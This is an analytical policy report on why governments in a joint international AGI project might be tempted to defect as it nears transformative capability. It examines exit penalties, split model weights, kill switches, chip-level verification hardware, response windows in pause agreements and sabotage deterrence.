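# Rising incentives to defect as a joint AI project nears transformative capability

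## What would a joint AI project be, and what would it mean to leave one?

A joint AI project, or joint lab, is a single effort to develop advanced AI that several governments fund and govern together. No such project has yet worked at the frontier, where private companies build the leading systems. Advocates point to older shared ventures: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; Airbus, the aircraft maker that four European countries founded to compete with Boeing; and Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. They favour a joint project partly because training the most capable models costs more than most states can spend, and partly because a country that built such models alone might gain power over all the others.

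That prospect also causes trouble inside the project, because a member that has helped build something so valuable may come to prefer owning it alone. Whether it would act on that preference depends a good deal on the terms it signed.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is one of the few proposals detailed enough to include vote shares and a draft treaty. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, published it in January 2026 as work in progress and warned that many of the details are surely wrong. The project's goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would come after that.

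Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could buy in later. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join.

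Under the plan, each founder's investment and votes would be proportional to its equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that respect the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would get no vote. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, including the choice of company to do the work, the limits on what values the AI may have, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), and any change to the treaty. According to Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty doesn't include this condition.

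The two-thirds rule restrains the United States, which would need roughly 15 more percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders together hold just enough to make up the difference. But the rule restrains everyone else more, since all the other holders combined have 48% and can pass nothing major without American consent. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so under the draft the United States could vote down any measure against itself.

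In return for their shares, members give up the right to build a rival. They agree not to train any model using more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) unless the project approves and can check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project that keep to the same limit count as "in good standing" and receive a share of profits, access to some models and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that break it lose all AI-related trade.

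The draft treaty has no article on withdrawal and no exit charge. It leaves open whether a member may leave, how much notice it must give, and what happens to its equity. A state that left and then trained a large model would presumably lose its good standing and therefore its AI trade. But that is a rule for outsiders, and applying it would take another two-thirds vote.

The gap is a little surprising, given that Forethought chose Intelsat as its model. Under the 1964 agreement that set up Intelsat (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966), any party could leave on three months' notice. The leaver's designated investor had to pay whatever it already owed, plus a sum towards the future costs of contracts that predated the notice. If the two sides could not agree on that sum within three months, Intelsat's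 governing committee set it. The remaining members then took over the leaver's share in proportion to their own. The Republic of China later used this sort of exit, giving notice on 10 September 1976 and leaving on 10 December, according to the United Nations Treaty Series.

Intelsat's exit payment covered bills but put no price on what a departing member had learned. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that members had free access to the system's inventions and technical data. The study also explains why the model is attractive for AGI. The United States began with about 60% of Intelsat's votes but needed a further 12.5 percentage points from its partners on fourteen kinds of important decision, and it accepted a cap of 40% when permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. Forethought's proposed AGI treaty is also interim, and members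 would replace it within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This interim treaty, which has no exit article, is therefore likely to be in force as the project nears AGI.

### A partnership of middle powers

A second type of project has a more modest aim. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, addresses what it calls AI bridge powers, which are countries with good researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It estimates that a leading training run cost about half a billion dollars in 2025 and projects a cost of $6.6 billion for 2028. Pooling would help with talent as well as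 money, since 87 of the hundred most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Members of this partnership would be trying to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues write that it "need not dominate the frontier" to be worth having, because its members want a supply of capable models that no foreign government can cut off, and more weight in negotiations over AI. They would have less reason to leave, because a member that left would again be too small to compete, which is why it joined. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities by itself. The temptation to leave and finish alone is strongest for a member large enough to do it, which in Forethought's design means above all the United States.

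### How large the prize might be

Transformative capability here means AI able to do most skilled work, including AI research, so that its holder's economic and military position changes sharply. This is a somewhat lower bar than Forethought's AGI. The inclusion of AI research matters because a system that can improve its successors may speed up everything that follows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The paper also reports the main doubt, that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project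 to develop AGI*, Forethought's author gives more weight than before to the chance that AI's acceleration of its own development will be fairly muted.

A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger notion, meaning a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes and keep that position. Experts disagree about whether AI could provide one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the best-known statements that it could. In one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of only months might be enough if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

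The disagreement is sharpest over nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that no lead in AI is likely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. Even without advanced AI, the defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities if missiles no longer got through.

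Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies in effect that deterrence has survived because defeating it costs too much, and that AI could make it cheaper. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Missile defence is then too expensive to be worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if automated engineering cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That example assumes a hundredfold fall, whereas Pimpale's forecast for military hardware in general is a possible tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make this interceptor cost the same as the missile. Savings on that scale could also help to pay for large satellite constellations to find submarines and mobile launchers.

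Fearon's point about rehearsal applies even if hardware gets cheaper, and Pimpale's list of what an attacker must overcome omits smuggled bombs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, and cite Coates, who judges it unlikely. On this evidence, a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state looks doubtful, though nobody can rule it out.

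Most of this argument concerns rivals, chiefly the United States and China, and applies only partly to partners. Fearon's reassurance covers states with nuclear weapons, and seven of Forethought's nine founding countries have none. Former partners would also start with much the same knowledge as the country that left, so its lead over them would have to come from something else, such as more chips or electricity. A member could also be tempted to leave without the prospect of a decisive advantage, since a large economic or military lead might be enough.

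Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. He is discussing preventive attacks, but the point applies equally to a government deciding whether to stay in a joint project. The government will act on its own estimate of the technology's value, which may be wrong.

### Leaving, and the price of leaving

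Governments leave international projects for many reasons, including elections and budget cuts. Defection here means something narrower: leaving the project in order to reach the prize alone. What tempts a member to defect is the exit gain, which is what it expects from leaving minus what it expects from staying, before any penalty. In symbols,

exit gain = [p × W + (1 − p) × F] − S

where p is the solo-finish probability, the chance that a member leaving now reaches the decisive capability first and on its own. W is the value of doing so, F is the value of having left and failed, and S is the value of staying.

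Suppose, with invented numbers, that succeeding alone is worth 100, failing after leaving is worth 5, and staying is worth 20. If a member has a 30% chance of succeeding alone, leaving is worth 33.5 and the exit gain is 13.5. The value of staying, S, depends on what the member expects its partners to do. If it suspects that one of them is about to leave and win, S falls and the exit gain rises, even though nothing in the laboratory has changed.

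An exit penalty is any loss that the agreement imposes on a member that leaves. It might be tariffs, forfeited equity, an end to chip supplies, or a cash payment, though cash may mean little to a state that expects to become far richer. In the example, a penalty worth 10 would be too small to keep the member from leaving, but 15 would be enough if the others could impose it. The members can set a fixed penalty at the start or agree on a scaled penalty that rises with the project's progress.

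A member can also defect without leaving, by keeping its seat and its access to the project's research while secretly training its own model. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, proposes a scheme for enforcing AI safety standards in which either confirmed noncompliance or withdrawal from the inspection regime would trigger penalties such as a halt to chip exports. The main difficulty in punishing a secret program is that the other members have to find it first. Forethought also worries that the United States might simply seize the data centres on its own soil, and proposes shared kill switches and split model weights to prevent this.

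The rest of this report is mainly about open withdrawal. A state that withdraws openly gives notice and a date, so the other members know whom to penalize and when, although it may well prepare in secret first. Anyone writing the article missing from Forethought's treaty would have to decide whether a penalty that the members set at the start can be large enough to keep them in until the work is done, and whether the penalty should instead rise as the project progresses.

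## Why does the gain from leaving rise as the project nears success?

A penalty that members fix at the start has to deter them from leaving even as the gain from leaving changes. That gain tends to rise as the work advances because a member that leaves late has less left to do on its own, the prize looks larger and more certain than it did when the members signed, and the others have less time to react. An example with invented numbers helps separate these three effects.

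### An illustrative example

Four equal members run a project that is certain to succeed. Joint success is worth 25 to each of them. A country that held the technology alone would get 100, and one that left and failed would get nothing. Nobody discounts the future, so a gain in two years counts as much as a gain today. A member that leaves with t years to go finishes alone with probability q = e^(−t), where e is about 2.718. This q replaces p in the general formula, so the member's exit gain is 100q − 25.

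| Time left when the member leaves | Chance of finishing alone (q) | Value of leaving (100q) | Exit gain (100q − 25) | Exit gain after a certain penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.135 | 13.5 | −11.5 | −41.5 |
| 1 year | 0.368 | 36.8 | 11.8 | −18.2 |
| 6 months | 0.607 | 60.7 | 35.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 months | 0.779 | 77.9 | 52.9 | 22.9 |
| At completion | 1 | 100 | 75 | 45 |

The expected gain from leaving is negative two years before completion. It is zero when q reaches 0.25, about 17 months before completion, and then rises at an increasing rate. The chance of finishing alone rises by about 4 percentage points in the three months after the two-year mark, and by 22 points in the last three months.

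Suppose a member who leaves is certain to face a penalty of 30. The penalty deters leaving as long as the gain from leaving, 100q − 25, is below 30, which means q must be below 0.55. The project passes that point about seven months before completion, and after that each member would do better to leave and accept the penalty. The table is also based on the assumption that every member expects the others to stay.

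### Three causes

The table changes only the amount of remaining work and keeps the prize at 100, but real governments would also revise their estimate of the prize. Forethought says American leaders might expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, or they might take seriously an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms could become a hundred thousand times more efficient within a year. It thinks the first view is more likely, but warns against assuming that countries close to AGI would behave as they do today. It uses this point to argue that partners could press the United States into joining. A project member that came to take an intelligence explosion seriously would hope to gain more by finishing alone.

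If the prize doubled for everyone, so that a sole holder got 200 and each partner's share was 50, the gain from leaving would double at every date. The penalty of 30 would then stop deterring exit 11 months before completion instead of seven. Growing confidence that the technology will work also raises the gain. If a member thought it had only an even chance of working, leaving and staying would each be worth half as much to that member, so the gain from leaving would also halve. As its doubts faded, the gain would rise to the figures in the table.

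The exit gain also depends on how much the partners can do in the time left. If they could halve a leaver's chance in a year, perhaps by refusing to sell it chips, the gain with a year left would be −6.6 instead of 11.8. If they could cut the chance by only a tenth in three months, the gain with three months left would still be 45.1. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause development together and finds that the time to respond shrinks in a similar way. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under six during the first two years of the pause.

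### What a leaver could take with it

The example makes the strong assumption that q reaches 1 at completion. The other three members would also have the finished system, so a member that left with a copy would have to shut them out to become the sole holder. A state that seized the machines on its own soil might be able to take the system and shut the others out at the same time. For any other member, q depends on what the member can take with it and how well the project runs without that member.

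Model weights add the most to the gain from leaving. They are files that a thief can copy, and near the end they contain the results of nearly all the project's work. They can also help with the remaining work, since the project is building AI that can do AI research.

A member that left without the weights would still have its know-how. The closest evidence of what it could build with that know-how is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. A proprietary model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average lag since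 January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Lags in particular skills can be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities and a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture. All of these figures describe public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lags could be longer.

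Developers without the leader's weights therefore seem to be roughly three to seven months behind. A departing member whose engineers had worked on the leading model might do better than that, given enough computing power. But even a few months would be too long if the others carried on. A member that left on the day of completion, without the weights, would already have lost. For such a member, q would fall towards the end instead of rising, so the table would not describe its situation. The table's steep rise fits a member that can take the weights or stop its partners from using theirs.

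Outside competitors would also limit what a country gains by leaving, because a developer four months behind the project could overtake a country that lost six months in moving out. Forethought's ban on outside training would remove most of these competitors. That would protect the project's lead, but also any member that breaks away with the weights.

A member leaving a joint project can take know-how more easily than computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chinese developers' experience gives some idea of what losing access would do. Unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot normally releases a major model every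 six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November date for a flagship model, which one of these people attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The other members of a joint project could similarly deny a departing member both chips and the use of their models' answers for training.

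A chip embargo would take time to work. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that pace held and old chips stayed in use, the world's total would double about as fast, and the share held by a country that could buy no new chips would halve in nine months. The country would still have 79% of its original share after three months, but only about 16% after two years. An embargo would therefore do great harm to a member that left with two years of work ahead of it, but very little to one that left with three months to go.

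A country that leaves also needs staff, though perhaps for a shrinking part of the work. Forethought proposes that the project hire an existing company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. All three are American-owned, so the United States would probably keep most of the engineers if it left. Forethought lists one threat its partners could make, which is to forbid their own citizens to work on an American project, but that threat weakens as AI takes over research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

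q therefore differs greatly between members. The country that has the largest data centres and the contractor's staff might have a good chance of finishing alone, while a small partner's chance could be close to zero at every stage.

### Designing the project to keep that chance low

In the example, the project needs no penalty if q never rises above 0.25, and a penalty of 30 is enough if q never rises above 0.55. So a project can try to keep q low instead of raising the penalty. Forethought's plan would try to do this in three ways.

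Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the nine founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible".

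On paper, the arrangement puts a founder that leaves alone at a strong disadvantage, because it lowers that founder's chance of winning the race and keeps its partners in it. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. An American government acting alone would be five short, while the other eight could decrypt the weights and carry on with their half of the machines.

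Seizure by the host state is much harder to guard against. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to use the decrypted weights to run the model. A project that used its AI for research every day would have working copies in American data centres when soldiers arrived. To keep the model, the United States would then have to extract the weights from the chips or keep the chips running as they were.

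Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe a technology meant for this sort of problem. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or refuse to run computations the parties had not approved. If the parties distrust each other, one bloc could design and build the enclosures for the other's chips. In a joint project, the other founders might build the enclosures that go into American data centres.

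Breaking the rules on training a large model would take many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that extracting a finished model may take only one. They suggest closely examining one device in every thousand from the production line. That would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of a thousand sabotaged devices, but by the same arithmetic only a 0.1% chance of catching a single one. They also doubt that the enclosures could resist attack without some supervision, and expect inspections to continue after the chips are installed, but a host that seized a data centre would presumably end those inspections.

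If a kill switch works by sending a command, the host can defeat it by cutting the cable. An expiring permission is harder to defeat, because the chip stops working unless the members renew the permission. Aarne and Petrie describe something close to this, in which the chip's software expires after, say, three months and the device locks. But three months can be too long near the end of a project. In the running example, a host that seized the machines with three months of work left could finish before they locked.

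The members could shorten the renewal period as completion approached, though this would have drawbacks. If one member's signature were enough to renew, the host would sign for itself. If renewal needed nearly everyone's signature, one or two members could blackmail the rest by threatening not to sign. Kill switches that any founder can use create the same risk.

The realistic aim of these devices is to delay a host state, not to stop it for good. The running example gives a rough idea of how much delay would be useful. Suppose that the time the host needs after a seizure to break the enclosures or rebuild what it has lost simply adds to t. About seven extra months would then keep q at 0.55 even if the seizure came on the day of completion, and the penalty of 30 would still be enough. That much delay would be hard to achieve with hardware that is still at the proposal stage, against a state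 that holds the chips and can assign its best engineers to them. The delay also helps only if the other members can continue without the host.

### When a head start is worth little

Aarne and Petrie also ask when the first party to break an agreement would gain too little for it to be worthwhile. Their model has two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. If one side cheats and the other finds out, both start racing. Cheating first does not pay if

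U × (1 − d) × w < 1

where U is the value of winning, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win.

Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement then holds as long as w, a cheating government's chance of winning, is below 0.74. They think fast detection would keep w well below that, perhaps close to one half, because the other side would start racing almost at once.

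For this reason they lean towards agreements in which the chips only report what they are doing, over agreements in which the chips block forbidden work. A country that secretly bypassed the block could build a long lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. When chips only report, the rival can drop its own restraint on the day it discovers the cheating. They would prefer blocking if a few hours of cheating were enough to win outright, which they consider implausible at present.

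The result carries over only partly to a joint project. In the running example, a sole holder gets 100 and a partner gets 25, so U is 4. With the same 10% risk of catastrophe, the limit on w falls from 0.74 to 0.28, and w passes it about 15 months before completion. Four partners split the benefits more ways than two blocs do, so each has more to gain by taking everything.

A government may not value the whole prize at four times a quarter of it. Aarne and Petrie calculate that U would be between 2 and 10 for states that valued territory and resources in strict proportion to their amount. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and near-indifference to further gains. They acknowledge that the outcome is sensitive to this choice, and that leaving becomes extremely tempting at 2 or above unless the risk of catastrophe is much higher than 10%. No evidence establishes what figure a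 government would use.

A joint project has one advantage over a pair of rivals, because a member that leaves must compete with several partners who know almost everything it knows. If four equal members broke up and raced from the same starting point, each would have about one chance in four of winning, and leaving would be worth 25, the same as staying. If the other three kept working together, the leaver's chance would probably be lower. In the example, the temptation to leave therefore comes entirely from the head start, and giving the remaining members reliable access to the weights would remove much of it.

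### When staying gains value too

The running example keeps the value of staying at 25 throughout. One could object that this builds in the conclusion. A real project's success is doubtful at first, and a share in it also becomes more valuable as success gets closer. If staying gained value as fast as leaving did, the exit gain would not rise.

The objection is correct about the size of the prize. Suppose both payoffs grow in proportion, so that the exit gain is V × (100q − 25), with V rising from 1 as the technology turns out to be more valuable. If q is 0.2, the exit gain goes from −5 to −10 when V doubles from 1 to 2, so members become more attached to the project. If q is 0.4, the gain goes from 15 to 30, so they become more tempted to leave. A growing prize therefore strengthens whichever preference the members already have, which depends on q. The case for rising temptation depends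 on q going up, which is why it matters so much who can take the weights and the machines.

Staying can also become more attractive relative to leaving if the members fear that a race would end in disaster, since leaving would start one. Concessions might also keep a member from leaving. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a side that is behind could use them to bring the leader into an agreement. In the running example, leaving is worth 60.7 six months before completion. The others could keep one tempted member by raising its share to 61, which would leave 13 for each of the other three, but they could not give all four members that much. Concessions are therefore most useful when only one member is strong enough to finish alone.

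Forethought's plan already includes something like this, since it gives the United States 52% of the equity. If failure is worth nothing and members value the prize in proportion to their share, a member breaks even on leaving when its chance of finishing alone equals that share. The United States would therefore break even at a 52% chance, which it would reach a little under eight months before completion on the example's timetable. The other eight founders would average less than 2% each, so money alone would give them little reason to stay. They would stay mainly because they couldn't build AGI alone and feared being shut out if someone else did.

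For the United States, some of the benefits of membership would also run out before the project ended. Forethought's reasons for joining include shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. By the last few months, the partners would have paid for most of the computing power, the chips would be in place, and AI might be doing much of the research. The United States would still have to share control and profits, but it would need less from its partners. Splitting the weights would help with this too, because the United States would still need its partners' consent on the last day of the project.

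## How long do the other members have to respond?

When a member leaves to finish the project alone, its partners have limited time to deny it the advantage. This response window is roughly the time the leaver needs to finish, minus the time its partners need to notice and act. The closest formal model is in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, which concerns two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development. One country starts six months behind the other and both stand still, whereas members of a joint project start level and keep working. The paper's reasoning therefore applies to joint projects better than its dates do.

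### Two rivals that agree to pause

Gan takes the setting from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

Gan's main starting numbers come from a later post, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It estimates, by judgment rather than measurement, that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

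Catching up takes longer than the lead itself because a follower learns from the leader. In the model, the follower's capability grows each month by its own research, a, plus a fixed share, δ, of the gap between the two countries, as it picks up methods that the leader has discovered. If a stays constant and the leader halts with a gap of G, the follower catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

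The follower learns a lot from the leader while the gap is wide but almost nothing once it is narrow, so it has to close the rest of the gap on its own. In Gan's main case, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Each government can keep to the pause or secretly resume development. Gan assigns a value to each outcome:

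- 3.2 for a government that secretly advances while its rival fails to respond
- 2.5 for each government if both keep to the pause
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 0.6 for a government that waits while its rival advances

These values come from simpler assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at another 4. If both pause or both race, they split the 4 evenly. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both keep to the pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5.

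A government that caught its rival cheating would restart its own program, because racing is worth more to it than waiting. The cheater would then get 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth the same 2.5 as compliance, so any higher chance deters it. This is a modest standard, since at 32% a government that cheated would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it.

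Inspectors in the model make discoveries at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the two governments spend. If they have 12 months to catch a cheater, an average of one discovery every 31 months gives them the required 32% chance. With less time they need a higher rate, which costs more. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither government will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, that buys an average of one discovery every 18 months, and inspectors then need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of catching a cheater. If they have less time than that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the governments gain by cooperating, and the agreement fails.

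### Why the time runs out

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has the same amount of research to do but can do it faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed for deterrence | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
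|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. By month 24 the two governments could still deter cheating if they spent enough, but cooperation would then be worth less to them than the 1.0 they would get from racing.

Cheaper monitoring postpones that date the most. Halving its cost would extend the agreement to month 31.8, but doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The countries could also commit the follower to doing as much safety research as the leader, and verify that it did. This would make a catastrophe less likely under the agreement, so cooperation would be worth more, and the agreement would last until month 25.5. Slow responses make the agreement end sooner. If the leader needed two months to restart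 its program, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

Gan acknowledges that the dates depend on the values placed on survival and control, and that there is no evidence for choosing those values, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, which is debatable. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months as planned and still reaches the final milestone first.

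The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The underlying scenario implies an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3% if they complete a 36-month pause. With those figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous. The finding that the window shrinks is more certain than any of these dates, because it requires only that both countries keep adding chips without advancing their AI.

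### Partners that start level

Gan also models rivals that are more alike, as members of a joint project would be. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, that is too fast for an agreement to start.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, whichever one cheats is ahead immediately, so the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement works if six months of progress is enough, but if it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

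If a member left with the weights and enough machines to match the joint project's pace, and the project kept working, the leaver would need as long as the project to finish. With Gan's values, the other members would have too little time to respond once a little under seven months of work remained, or nearly nine months if they needed two months to organise a response.

Gan's values make cheating only mildly attractive, since getting away with it is worth 1.28 times as much as cooperating. In the running example, sole possession is worth four times a partner's share. Suppose one of the four members secretly starts to build its own version and will certainly win if nobody notices, but the other three can cut its chance of winning to 10% if they notice in time. If sole possession is worth 100, that member can expect 25 if it stays loyal, 100 if it cheats unnoticed and 10 if it is caught. The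 others therefore need an 83% chance of catching it in time to make cheating no better than staying loyal. If detection takes 18 months on average, they would need 32 months to have that chance.

The response also has to leave the cheater worse off than a loyal member. If its partners broke up the project and all four raced as equals, the cheater could still expect 25, so it would be no worse off. Monitoring would then deter a member from cheating only if it was certain that its partners would catch it. The partners would do better to stick together, or to penalize the cheater as well as breaking up the project.

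Partners may be able to monitor one another more cheaply than rivals can, because their staff work side by side and can check which machines anyone has used. At half of Gan's monitoring cost, the shortest workable window falls from 6.9 months to about 3.5 months. If a member announces its departure, its partners don't have to detect it and can use the whole window to respond.

A joint project could recreate the problem in Gan's model if it paused near the end for safety testing. Suppose it stopped with 12 months of work left while its members kept adding chips. By Gan's formula, a member that left a year into the pause could finish in seven months, and one that left after two years could finish in under four.

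Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says the two-country deal carries the same danger, because the race after a breakdown would be much faster than if the countries had never signed. Unused chips are only part of the reason. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and a consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The paper points out that a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once. Members of a joint project would likewise know every technique the project had set aside.

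### Finishing first or cutting off supplies

The simplest response is for the other members to carry on and try to finish first. Gan's assumption about computing power gives a rough idea of their chances. Suppose six months of work remain at the full project's pace, both sides have the weights, and nobody adds chips. A member that left with a quarter of the machines would need 12 months, while the other three would need just under seven. If the United States left Forethought's project and kept the half of the machines located on its soil, both sides would need about eight and a half months.

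Carrying on with the project is therefore a good response if a small member defects, but a risky one if the largest member does. Both sides would also be racing, with whatever risk of disaster that brings.

The others could also try to slow the leaver down. A chip embargo would work too slowly near the end of the project. Measures that disable installed chips work much faster, but the members have to agree on them and build them in beforehand.

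Plan A relies on such measures. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario, each country would hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without starting a world war. The summary estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, so there would be few machines to find elsewhere.

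A joint project could borrow the idea by placing most of its machines outside the country most able to finish alone, though the United States might well refuse to join on those terms. Kill switches could also help a defector. Under Forethought's plan, a member that had secretly moved the weights to its own machines could shut down its partners' machines as it left.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a harsher deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. Their methods would range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be relatively easy. Their proposal is for rivals, but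 a member that left a joint project to finish alone would be making the same kind of bid.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), see merit in this because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But they doubt that large state-backed projects will remain vulnerable to cyberattack, and AI-assisted surveillance may also make covert sabotage impractical. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues cite further critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work".

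A treaty could authorise sabotage in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that does this. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. The draft would ban the most capable AI rather than set up a joint project to build it, but it deals with the same problem of a member that breaks away. Any party could use cyberattacks, seizures or military force to stop a state from developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, that party would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

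Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. In Forethought's project, the United States is the member most likely to finish alone, and it is hard to imagine Canada or the Netherlands attacking a data centre in Virginia. China, which is outside the project, could make the threat more credibly.

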